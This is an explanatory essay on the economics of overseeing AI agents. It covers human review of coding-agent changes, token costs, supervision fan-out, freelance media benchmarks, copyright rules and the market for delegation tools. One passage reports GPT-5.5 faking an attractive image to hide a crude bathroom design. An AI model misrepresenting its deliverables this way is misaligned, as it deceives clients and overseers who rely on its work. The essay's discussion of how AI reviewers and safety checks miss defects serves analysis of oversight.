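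Better tools can also shorten a review without making it less thorough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a review screen should make it easy to challenge an agent's claims. It describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. If the agent attached a recording of what happens when a card is declined, the engineer might check in 15 minutes what used to take an hour. The break-even defect rate would fall from 4% to 1%, and the shop would have reason to review many changes it would otherwise let through.

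The formula is hard to use because few of the organisations in the LeadDev survey track the defects that reach users, and the rest can't know their own q. A company that doesn't measure defects will see the cost of review in its regular wage bill, but will notice the benefit only when something goes wrong.

### Adding an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer affects whether human review is worth paying for much more than a cheaper agent does. Suppose 20% of changes have a serious defect and an AI reviewer catches 80% of these before the engineer sees them. The defect rate falls to 4%, which is the engineer's break-even point. An hour of the engineer's time now prevents $100 of losses instead of $500. If the AI reviewer caught 90%, the same hour would be worth $50, and the shop should stop paying for it.

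This assumes that the engineer is as good at finding the defects the AI missed as at finding any others. The result is quite different if the two tend to miss the same defects, or if the engineer is especially good at finding what the AI misses:

| Share of the remaining defects the engineer catches | Value of the engineer's hour | Changes still defective after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because both miss mostly the same defects | $20 | 3.6% |
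| 50%, because their misses are unrelated | $100 | 2.0% |
| 90%, because the engineer is good at what the AI misses | $180 | 0.4% |

The engineer's hour is worth least when the most defects reach customers. The shop would see that its engineer rarely finds anything, conclude that the code is good, and drop the review. The shop would be right that the review isn't worth $100, but without it the average change would cost $200 in undetected defects. The shop needs a different kind of check, such as a model from another company or a comparison with the old payment code.

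Both extremes are realistic. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed, which is even worse than the first row. The project maintainers who judged agents' solutions for METR added much more. An engineer who knows the shop's customers is probably closer to the maintainers when judging how refunds should work, but closer to the testers when approving yet another command after dozens that afternoon.

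Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. A shop that adds a second, similar AI reviewer might expect it to catch 80% of the remaining defects and cut the defect rate from 4% to 0.8%. The rate could stay at 4%, and the shop may have dismissed its engineer because it expected the lower rate.

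### What agents cost to run

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The cost of a completed task is roughly

unit cost = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price falls by 80% but the agent uses eight times as many tokens because it now plans, tests its work and consults other agents, each attempt costs 60% more.

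Token use has grown enormously where people can use agents freely. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies how people use Codex. Most of its authors work for OpenAI. The median researcher at the company generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The price per token would have had to fall by at least 98% to keep the researcher's bill the same. These figures are per person, so the growth includes both longer tasks and more tasks.

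OpenAI's spending on agents has risen quickly. The company reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Tunguz reads the company's chart as showing a median of $14 a day in late March. By November, according to Udinmwen, top researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day. The shop's engineer costs $800 a day at $100 an hour. The median researcher's agents in August therefore cost more than three-quarters as much as the engineer, and the top researchers' agents in November cost almost 29 times as much. OpenAI calculated its August figures at the prices it charges outside developers, so its own costs are probably lower.

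OpenAI's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had found someone elsewhere who used even more, and acknowledged that cost had become a "huge issue". A given agent task costs less than it did, but the heaviest users are spending more.

These bills don't give the cost per completed task, because they don't show how many tasks the agents completed. Benchmark scores can likewise hide how much computing a system used. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that a system that wins by using far more computing than its rival doesn't necessarily have a better method. It cites a study of web agents in which agents with extra memory and skill modules rarely beat a plain agent with the same token budget. A company choosing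 between agents should therefore compare their cost per accepted result.

Many individuals instead pay a fixed subscription fee, so another task costs them nothing extra until they reach the plan's usage limit and must wait or pay more. This makes the cost of each task hard to see. A freelancer with most of the month's allowance left has no financial reason to avoid a third attempt at a task, but one who has nearly run out may check the second attempt more carefully instead of starting again.

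For difficult tasks, the success rate matters more than the agent's price. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 35% of the time, OpenAI's October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks. An engineer paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each result, and the agent starts again after each failure. A success then costs $429 on average. Cutting the agent's price to $5 reduces this to $300, while doubling the success rate at the old price reduces it to $214, because each failure wastes the engineer's hour as well as the agent's fee. Tunguz, who compares agents to a factory's second and third shifts, describes engineers stuck untangling a "50% scrap rate" from machines that ran all night.

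### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics studied this question long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It can be written as

fan-out = N ÷ A + 1

where N is how long a robot can be left alone and A is how much attention it then needs. If a coding agent works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the engineer's time, the engineer can supervise six. Each agent takes up 10 minutes of every hour, so six of them fill the hour.

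By this formula, if an agent finishes the same work in 10 minutes instead of 50, fan-out falls from six to two. The shop's output doesn't fall, because the engineer still gets through six pieces of work an hour. Longer tasks don't necessarily raise fan-out either. An agent that works for five hours and produces an hour's worth of review also gives a fan-out of six. One person can oversee more work only if each piece needs less attention.

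Real supervisors do worse than the formula predicts. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the attention a robot needs into deciding which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. Deciding and remembering take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Wood also found that people left their simulated robots alone for less time than the robots could have worked unaided. Users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robots to solve small problems.

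Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people supervising four simulated military drones and added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = N ÷ (A + W) + 1

where W is how long a drone waits because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. A 10-minute wait would reduce the engineer's six agents to three and a half. In the simulation, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed people only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, the engineer should plan for about four pieces of work an hour instead of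 six.

Waiting usually does less harm in software than in drone operations, where a drone that waits may miss its target. A coding agent waiting for an answer mostly loses time. If agents are cheap, the engineer can start 20 and let most of them sit idle, but can still review at most six pieces of work an hour. The more serious danger is an agent that doesn't stop when it should. For example, an agent that has misunderstood the refund rules will keep building on its mistake until somebody notices.

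Most Codex users stay well below these limits. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of users with company accounts and 63.9% of those with individual accounts never ran two agents at once. Most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more at some point. These figures show each person's peak, and agents counted as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds, so a person who reached five may have done so only briefly.

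Running times give a better idea of a normal day. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is an average of about three agents per person if they run only during working hours, and fewer if some run overnight.

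People may be able to supervise more than three agents. Olsen and Wood describe "task saturation", where another robot would be useless because there is nothing more for it to do, and many Codex users may have only one job that needs doing. OpenAI's staff also have training, colleagues who share their methods and no usage limits. But some heavy users seem to be running out of attention. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number feel "mentally fried" from trying to supervise several fast-moving agents at once.

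### More work to check, or less checking

Some people expect cheaper agents to increase the demand for oversight, because companies will delegate much more work and somebody will have to check it. The volume is growing. The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Johnston and colleagues also used an AI classifier to estimate how long individual users' requests would take an experienced person. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Others expect companies to stop checking work when little is at stake.

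Both can happen at the same company. Suppose the shop delegates 100 important changes a month, each of which its engineer spends an hour reviewing, and 100 minor ones that nobody reviews. If the agent costs $50 per change and the engineer costs $100 an hour, the shop spends $15,000 on the important changes and $5,000 on the minor ones. If the agent's price falls to $5 and the shop keeps both budgets the same, it can afford 143 important changes and 1,000 minor ones. The engineer spends 43% more hours on review, but the share of changes that anyone reviews falls from half to one in eight. The number of reviewed changes grows more slowly because most of their cost is the engineer's time, which hasn't become cheaper.

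Many of the new tasks will be worth doing only if nobody spends long on them. Rewriting the description of a slow-selling product might be worth $30 to a shop, which is too little to justify a $50 agent. If the agent costs $5 and has a 20% chance of making a mistake that loses the shop $50, the shop gains $15 on average. An hour's review would turn that gain into a loss. Much of agents' extra output will be like this, so oversight is unlikely to grow in proportion to output.

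People can also check a large volume of work by reading a sample. Suppose an agent misunderstands the delivery policy and misstates it on 4% of 1,000 product pages. An engineer who reads 50 pages at random, and recognises the mistake on sight, has an 87% chance of finding it. The chance would be almost the same with 10,000 pages. One correction to the agent's instructions could then fix every affected page. Sampling works much less well when every mistake has a different cause, as it may in a series of unrelated changes to payment code, because finding one mistake does little to fix the others.

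When the stakes are high, a growing volume of work can make even useful review too expensive. Suppose the engineer already has a full week of risky changes to read, and each hour of reviewing them prevents $300 of losses. An hour spent on anything else then costs the shop $300 rather than the engineer's $100 wage, and the break-even defect rate for other changes rises from 4% to 12%. Some changes that were worth reviewing last year will no longer be reviewed, even though demand for oversight has risen. The shop could hire another engineer, but finding one who can judge payment code takes time.

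Catalini and colleagues expect this squeeze to get worse. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so companies will have increasing reason to release unverified work. Their model is theoretical and may underestimate how much work people can verify with sampling and better review tools, but their concern about who bears the losses doesn't depend on that. If a defect costs the shop $1,000 and its customers $4,000, the shop's own break-even rate is 20%, while the rate for everyone together is still 4%. At rates between 4% and 20%, dropping the review saves the shop money but leaves people as a whole worse off.

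Better agents could reduce the demand for review even if the total number of defects stayed the same. If 4% of changes are defective and the engineer catches half of the defects, finding one takes 50 hours of review and costs $5,000. If agents then became ten times as reliable and the shop gave them ten times as much work, the same number of defects would reach the engineer. But finding each one would take 500 hours and cost $50,000, ten times the loss it would prevent. The shop would be right to stop reviewing ordinary changes, and its customers would then encounter twice as many defects as before.

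Current evidence fits a mix of the two predictions. Faros AI found that as teams used more AI, reviews took much longer and more changes were merged without review. Neither finding measures the total time people spend on oversight, nor would a count of approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a large volume of code passing a human checkpoint doesn't show how closely anyone looked or whether the checkpoint changed any decisions.

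Total hours of oversight will probably rise over the next few years at companies that give agents riskier work, because agents still fail often on long tasks and mistakes there are expensive. But the share of work that people check will probably fall almost everywhere. The shop's engineer may spend more time on review next year than this year, nearly all of it on payments and customer records, while agents rewrite the rest of the site without anyone reading the code.

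## Film, video, audio and design work

Anyone can watch the water bottle company's 90-second film and check the price and the label in a few more minutes, while reading the shop's new payment code could take an engineer all afternoon. Review is often faster in media work than in software, but harder to automate, because a program can't reliably tell whether a film is good. Both differences are reasons to expect people to keep reviewing films after they have stopped reading most code. The laws, contracts and union agreements that people often cite as protection for human creative work require much less than such review.

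### From a brief to a finished film

In May 2026, the video company Runway launched an agent that does nearly all the work of making a video. According to Runway (2026), the user explains what the video is for, and the agent proposes a concept, story beats and a visual style. It then generates the scenes, voiceover, dialogue and music and assembles them into a video ready to publish. Adobe has instead added agents to programs that professionals already use. Users describe the result they want, and its Firefly AI Assistant carries out the steps in Photoshop, Premiere and other programs (*Firefly AI Assistant now available in public beta*, 2026). In June, Adobe (2026) also began putting an assistant inside those programs.

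For the bottle film, the marketing manager would correct the agent's script and storyboard while changes were still easy to make. The agent would then generate several takes of each shot and edit the best ones together. After the manager approved that cut, the agent would make a vertical version for phones, a 15-second version and perhaps a German one, and export each in the format its platform needs. Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) focuses on these last steps, such as adapting work to new formats, updating versions and preparing files for delivery.

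Adobe and Runway both describe the user as the person in charge. Adobe says users define the vision, shape the details and choose what works. Retta (2026) writes in *Inside Our Approach to Building Runway Agent* that Runway built the second version of its agent so that users wouldn't lose control of the process. Both companies sell to creative professionals, so they would probably say this even if users rarely changed anything.

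One recent film involved very few human decisions. In November, a filmmaker who goes by anabology released a four-minute music film made with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to claudia.gallery's *Fable* (2026), the project's own account, Claude wrote the lyric, painted the sets in code, had other AI models produce 61 still images and more than 100 video takes, and cut the film into 49 shots. The listed image and video costs total about $210, excluding Claude, the song and 23 of the takes. anabology wrote the brief, approved the plan and gave only one note, which was that the first version used the wrong song.

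Claude picked the song from 14 takes without hearing any of them, and its choice turned out to be the worst. anabology chose another by ear. Claude had timed every shot of the singer to the first song, so it had to remake nearly the whole film, which took three more hours. A person could have listened to all 14 takes in about an hour before Claude filmed anything. anabology had no notes on the pictures, but had already directed nine films about the same character. A first-time client would probably have asked for more changes.

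### What a program can check

A program can check that the bottle film lasts 90 seconds, that the file has the right format, that the speaker's lips match the voice and that the price on screen matches the brief. These checks catch serious mistakes, but they don't show whether a joke works or a smile looks false. Nobody can write a test for "make it feel calmer" the way an engineer can for "no refund exceeds the original charge", and two people watching the film may disagree about whether it feels calmer.

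Agents also have trouble seeing their own work. *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers* (Zieminski, 2026) tested the model on seven design briefs on the day of its release. The model did best on grid-based work such as posters, icons and charts. It drew by writing coordinates without seeing the result, and showing it one screenshot fixed most of the faults. It could review animations only as still frames, so it might miss jerky motion that any viewer would notice. A later model may be able to watch animations, but it would still have to guess what the client likes.

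Epoch AI found a similar limit when it tried to automate its own graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) showed Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the house style and asked for a new graphic. The model included too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. But they dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because the model usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Agents seem to need less help when someone has already decided what to show.

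### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on whether clients would accept agents' media work comes from 240 real freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected each project's brief, input files and finished work, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. According to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, the largest categories were video and animation (13%), 3D modelling (12%), graphic design (11%), game development (10%) and audio (10%). One client, a tree-care company, wanted a minute-long animated advertisement set to a voiceover it supplied, and another wanted five short animations of a new pair of earbuds.

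A human evaluator reads the brief, compares the agent's work with the freelancer's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the work they had ordered. The agent's work has to be at least as good as the freelancer's, but evaluators forgive small flaws if the freelancer's work has similar ones. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that design work could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

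Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time and took 11 minutes on average, partly because most of the early work was obviously bad. The researchers expect agreement to fall and evaluations to take longer as agents improve. The evaluators also tried to set aside their own taste, which a real client has no reason to do. The bottle maker's marketing manager might reject a film that a reasonable client would accept.

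In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Others drew childlike pictures from basic shapes, used robotic voices, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. A simple program could have detected the short video and the corrupt files, but probably not the bad drawings.

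Agents have improved quickly since then. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The model had up to 24 hours per project, professional design software, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, so the better setup explains some of the gain. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the score covers all 240 projects, Fable 5.2 matched or beat the freelancer on about 99 of them.

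The agents in the original study were told not to ask questions, and nobody gave them feedback. A client who could answer one question or ask for one revision might accept more of their work. But the index leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores wouldn't mean that agents could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained.

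Anthropic's figure combines all types of work, so it could hide large differences between them. Video and animation make up only 13% of the projects, so a model could score 41.3% without completing any of them. In the original study, the few successes were mostly in audio and images, such as sound effects for a retro game, a voice separated from its accompaniment, and Halloween advertisements for a food company. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models produced smoother animation for the tree-care advertisement and matched it better to the voiceover, but judged that no client would have accepted Fable 5's version as finished. Unlike in coding, success on the index did not fall as projects took people longer, so clients can't assume that short projects are safer to delegate.

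AI judges are still poor substitutes for the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human rate. But it passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. If an agency had sent clients everything the judge passed from GPT-5.5, at least 65% of those projects would have been unacceptable. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help an agency choose an agent, but it isn't reliable enough to decide which projects to deliver.

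Some faults are also hard for people to see. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved the design.

### What human selection adds

anabology's choice of song suggests that a person can improve an agent's work just by picking the best version. The clearest experiments on this used poems. In *Artificial intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2021), Köbis and Mossink had an early language model, GPT-2, continue the opening lines of human poems. They paired each human poem either with the best of the machine's attempts, as chosen by people, or with a random one. Readers could tell the random poems from human ones but couldn't reliably do so with the selected ones. Human selection was enough to hide the difference.

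Newer models may not need human selection to satisfy ordinary readers. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) tested poems that ChatGPT wrote in the style of famous poets, without picking out the best. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was by AI or a human 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to rate the AI's poems higher. Most of these readers knew little about poetry, and experts might have reacted differently. A film also has many more ways to go wrong than a short poem. Still, the two studies suggest that human selection adds less as models improve, at least when the aim is to please a general audience.

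Similar experiments with film would be fairly easy to run. An agent could make ten versions of an advertisement, and viewers could compare the versions chosen by a creative director, by an AI judge and at random. If viewers liked all three equally, a company would have little reason to pay the director to choose, unless it cared about something other than viewers' reactions.

### Rules that call for a person

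US copyright law gives companies a reason to keep people doing some of the creative work. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects only what a human author has created. In its view, writing and revising prompts alone generally doesn't give a user enough control over the output to be its author, nor does picking one output from several. A person can hold copyright in a script they wrote, a drawing of theirs that remains visible in the output, their creative changes to the output, or their creative arrangement of generated material. The office had applied similar reasoning in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. Its author kept the copyright in the text and the arrangement but not in the individual pictures.

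On this reasoning, anabology's brief, note and choice of song would probably support only a weak copyright claim to the film. That would matter to a studio that hopes to sell a film for decades. It may matter less to the bottle maker, which may want its film to sell bottles for only three months and would still have trademark protection for its name and logo. Copyright also rewards creating a work rather than checking it, so a writer could own the script of a film that nobody had watched before its release.

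Netflix's August 2025 guidance asks production partners to tell the company how they plan to use generative AI, and requires written approval for uses such as generated material in the finished programme or a digital copy of a performer. For early sketches that meet its conditions, telling Netflix may be enough. These rules require a person to approve the plan, but they don't require anyone to choose between shots. A streaming service will presumably watch a series before releasing it, but it would do that without any rule on AI.

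The agreements that Hollywood's unions reached with the studios in 2023 mostly protected people's work and likenesses. Under the writers' agreement, AI output did not count as literary material, so it could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. Companies had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI, and could not require writers to use AI. These terms protected writers whom a company had hired, but didn't oblige the company to hire one for every project. Under the actors' agreement, producers generally needed a performer's consent to make and use a digital replica. To use an entirely artificial performer, they had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. A performer who consents to a replica may never see the finished scene. Such agreements also bind only the companies that sign them, and a bottle maker whose film has no real performers may never have signed one.

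Disclosure rules usually require only a label, which software can add. A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in their advertisements. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, but allows a less intrusive form for works that are evidently artistic or fictional. Under the Act, a publisher need not label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption doesn't cover deepfake videos, so if the bottle maker's film requires a label, closer review by its director wouldn't remove that requirement.

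### Forty versions of one advertisement

People seem likely to stop reviewing advertising variants before other media work. Each version reaches few people and is soon forgotten, so a weak one does little harm. Copyright hardly matters for a banner that runs for a week. Advertisers can also count clicks and sales, which gives them an automatic check that most films lack.

The cost of review supports this argument more for still images than for video. The stills for anabology's film cost about 13 cents each, while a 15-second look by a reviewer paid $100 an hour costs 42 cents, about three times as much. A 15-second video would cost $13 at the film's rate of roughly $52 a minute, so a company would have little reason to save 42 cents by not watching it once. This would change if video became as cheap as still images are now, or if a company made thousands of versions.

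Clicks are also a worse check than they seem. If 1% of viewers click one version and 1.2% click another, an advertiser would need to show each about 43,000 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing forty versions this way would take about 1.7 million showings, which a large retailer can manage but a small bottle maker probably can't. Mistakes can also attract clicks, and a version that showed the bottle at half its real price might well get the most.

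A program can catch a wrong price by comparing it with the brief, but it is less likely to detect that a picture is offensive in one of the countries where it will run. An offensive picture could do damage far greater than the value of the whole campaign. If all forty versions come from the same approved film, they will share most of its faults, and a person can catch those by watching the film carefully. The bottle maker's creative director might watch the 90-second film ten times and look at a few of the banners made from it, without checking the rest.

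## Whether delegation tools stay separate products or become built-in features

A creative director who watches one film closely but checks only a few of its forty banners needs software that queues the banners, holds back unapproved ones and records who approved the rest. An engineer at the same shop needs much the same for code. Startups have sold these delegation tools as separate products since about 2023, while AI model makers have built their own versions into their agents. Both groups have grown very fast so far. The startups have the best prospects where they do something a model maker has little reason to do, such as sending work to a rival's cheaper model, and the worst where their product only makes up for a weakness that the next model won't have.

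### The parts of delegation infrastructure

Suppose the shop's engineer hands over the payment migration before going home. Task intake turns the request into a job for an agent. The engineer might type the request, assign a ticket to the agent, or write a rule that starts a job whenever an error report arrives. An isolated workspace gives the agent its own copy of the code, so it can't break the live shop or overwrite another agent's files. Permissions limit what the agent may read, run and change.

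Coordination software divides a large job among several agents, perhaps one for the customer records and one for the checkout page, and then combines their work. Memory keeps the shop's refund rule for the next night's run, so the engineer doesn't have to retype it. Automatic review checks the changes before a person sees them. Logs record each command, edit and approval, so if customers report double charges in March, the engineer can find out which agent changed the retry code and who approved the change. A marketplace for human reviewers lets a shop without an engineer hire one for an hour to check the result.

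| Part | An early separate product | A large product with its own version |
|---|---|---|
| Task intake | Cognition's Devin, which took requests in Slack (2024) | GitHub Copilot (2025) |
| Isolated workspaces | E2B (2023) | Codex and Google's Jules (2025) |
| Permissions | Okta's access controls for agents (2025) | Claude Code, from its launch (2025) |
| Coordination of several agents | CrewAI's paid version (2024) | Claude Code (2025) |
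| Memory | Mem0 (2024) | ChatGPT (2024) |
| Automatic review | CodeRabbit (2023) | GitHub Copilot (2025) |
| Logs | LangSmith (2023) | GitHub Copilot (2025) |
| Human reviewers | PullRequest (2017) | None of these |

Where a separate product came first, a large product usually added its own version within about two years. This didn't put the separate sellers out of business. CodeRabbit was still selling code reviews in 2026, though Graphite, another code review company, joined Cursor in December 2025. For permissions, the built-in feature came first. Claude Code asked before running commands from the start, and Okta, which sells login systems, later offered companies a way to control what agents from any maker can access.

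The companies that make the large coding agents don't seem to offer human review. PullRequest hired out experienced engineers to read other companies' code, and the security company HackerOne bought it in 2022. A model maker that wanted to offer such a service would have to recruit and vet engineers, which is a very different business from selling computing.

### Why separate tools might last

Many companies use models from more than one maker, and a separate tool can send each job to the model that suits it. According to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, Cursor's own coding model cost a tenth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. A company that moved 80% of its tokens from Opus to Cursor's model would cut its bill by 72%, provided the cheaper model needed no more tokens or attempts. Anthropic has little reason to let Claude Code send work to competitors'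 models. Using several makers' models also helps with review, since paddo found that another company's model often caught serious bugs that Claude had missed in its own work.

Established companies can offer a choice of models too. In October 2025 GitHub announced that its customers would be able to use one screen to run agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. GitHub already stores its customers' code and their discussions about it, so a startup that offers only the choice of agents would struggle to compete.

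Customers may also want a supervisor that is independent of the model's maker. Anthropic designed the check in Claude Code's automatic mode, commissioned the experiment that tested it, and benefits when people trust its agents with more work, so a bank might reasonably want somebody else to do the checking. The bank would still have to look into which model the supervisor runs on and who owns the supervisor. Another company's reviewer may miss the same bugs as Claude if it runs on Claude, and a company that is independent when the bank signs the contract may later be owned by a model maker, as has happened to Cursor since 2025.

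The third reason is that useful records depend on a customer's own systems. A log entry about a refund is more useful if it links to the order, the ticket that asked for the change and the list of people who may approve one. A company that has connected all this won't want to do it again for another product. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) makes this argument about Claude Code, which customers have built into their release systems and compliance procedures "at a depth that a model swap does not dislodge." PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%. The difficulty of switching therefore protects whichever vendor a customer connected first, and by this estimate that is more often a model maker than a startup.

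### Why model makers might absorb them

A model maker can train its model with the same tools the model will later use. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt thousands of tasks with one particular command for editing files and get good at using it. It may make more mistakes in another company's software that has a different command. Choi writes that OpenAI's coding models feel better in Codex than in a generic chat window because Codex supplies file lists, changes and command results in a structured form and enforces a routine for deciding when the work is done.

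*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that training a model inside its harness gives users the strengths of both. Its example is Cursor, which started with the tool and added a model later. Any company with both a tool and a model can therefore have this advantage, including a startup that can afford the training.

Model makers also learn from a very large number of users. Each time somebody interrupts Claude Code, Anthropic gets a record of where the agent may have gone wrong, and it has studied half a million of these records. Cursor and Cognition can also learn from plenty of their own sessions, but a startup that sells only memory or only workspaces sees much less of each task.

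Bundling is harder for a startup to compete with. In 2025 Anthropic included Claude Code in its $20-a-month subscription, and OpenAI included Codex in ChatGPT's paid plans. A subscriber who already has an agent pays nothing extra for its task queue, permissions and review screen. A separate product at $20 a month would have to be worth $20 a month more to that subscriber than the built-in features.

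Better models also make some of the surrounding software unnecessary. For the 25-hour run, Choi wrote the goal, plan, working instructions and a running status report in four files that Codex could reread to stay on task. By the time Choi's account came out, OpenAI had added a plan mode to Codex that breaks a task into steps for the user to review and asks about anything unclear. A startup selling planning software for Codex would have lost much of its market to that update.

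This argument applies to reminders, plans and other tools that make up for a model's poor memory, but not to permissions, isolated workspaces or logs. A more capable agent can do more damage, and the business using it will still want to know what it did. But a lasting need for these features doesn't guarantee that companies can make money selling them separately, because a model maker can include permissions and logs as easily as plans.

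### Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the best-known test of whether a company can survive by selling a product built on other companies' models. Dotan (2025) reported in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* that it had reached $500 million in annualised revenue by June 2025 but was spending more to serve its customers than they paid. Much of that spending went to Anthropic, an important supplier and also Cursor's fiercest competitor.

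Cursor's revenue kept growing after Claude Code arrived. The research firm Sacra estimates that it rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026. Claude Code also grew quickly, and Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its revenue at over $2.5 billion by February 2026. In a market growing this fast, a company can lose market share to a built-in rival and still double its sales, so these figures don't show whether customers prefer separate products or built-in features.

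In *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, the commentator ethanding writes that Cursor tried to compete with the model makers by building a cheaper model, workflows for business users, design features, and harnesses for long runs that ethanding considers more sophisticated than Claude Code's. According to ethanding, the cheaper model worked, but users still went back to Claude for hard problems.

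In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed an agreement to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, explains the purchase as an attempt to help xAI's model, Grok, catch up at writing code. When the sale closed in August, Cursor (2026) said the attraction was computing power, which would allow stronger models that cost less to run. A model maker now owns one of the most successful separate tools, although Cursor hasn't been fully absorbed, since it still sells its editor under its own name.

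Windsurf, a smaller rival, was split between Google and Cognition in July 2025. OpenAI's reported $3 billion offer had lapsed and Google made a deal instead, according to McKay's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology and hire the chief executive and some of the research staff. The licence was non-exclusive and Google took no stake, according to ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal*. Days later Cognition bought the product, the brand and the remaining team. Neither company disclosed the price, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*.

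Google evidently wanted the people more than the product, which had $82 million in annual recurring revenue. Windsurf also depended on Anthropic's models, which gave Anthropic power over it. The American Bazaar notes that a month before the sale, Anthropic sharply cut the model access it sold directly to Windsurf. OpenAI was then trying to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic didn't want to supply a competitor. In a message to staff about the purchase, Cognition listed the Windsurf editor first among the things it was getting, "now with full access to the latest Claude models."

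### Cognition, Manus and video

Cognition is the strongest evidence that a separate vendor can last, though its agent, Devin, started poorly. Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Devin completed only 3 of 20 real engineering tasks in an early outside test, and that its price of $500 a month put many users off. In April 2025 Cognition introduced a plan that started at $20. It then bought Windsurf, which gave it an editor for developers who want to direct the work themselves, alongside Devin for jobs they would rather hand over.

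Cognition's annualized revenue had reached $492 million by May 2026. It was almost $900 million in September, according to the company's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and more than $1.4 billion in December, when the company was valued at $78 billion (Cognition, 2026). Its valuation rose roughly in line with revenue. Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, calculates that investors paid about 53 times revenue in both May and September, and the December round works out at roughly 55 times. Those prices still assume many more years of growth.

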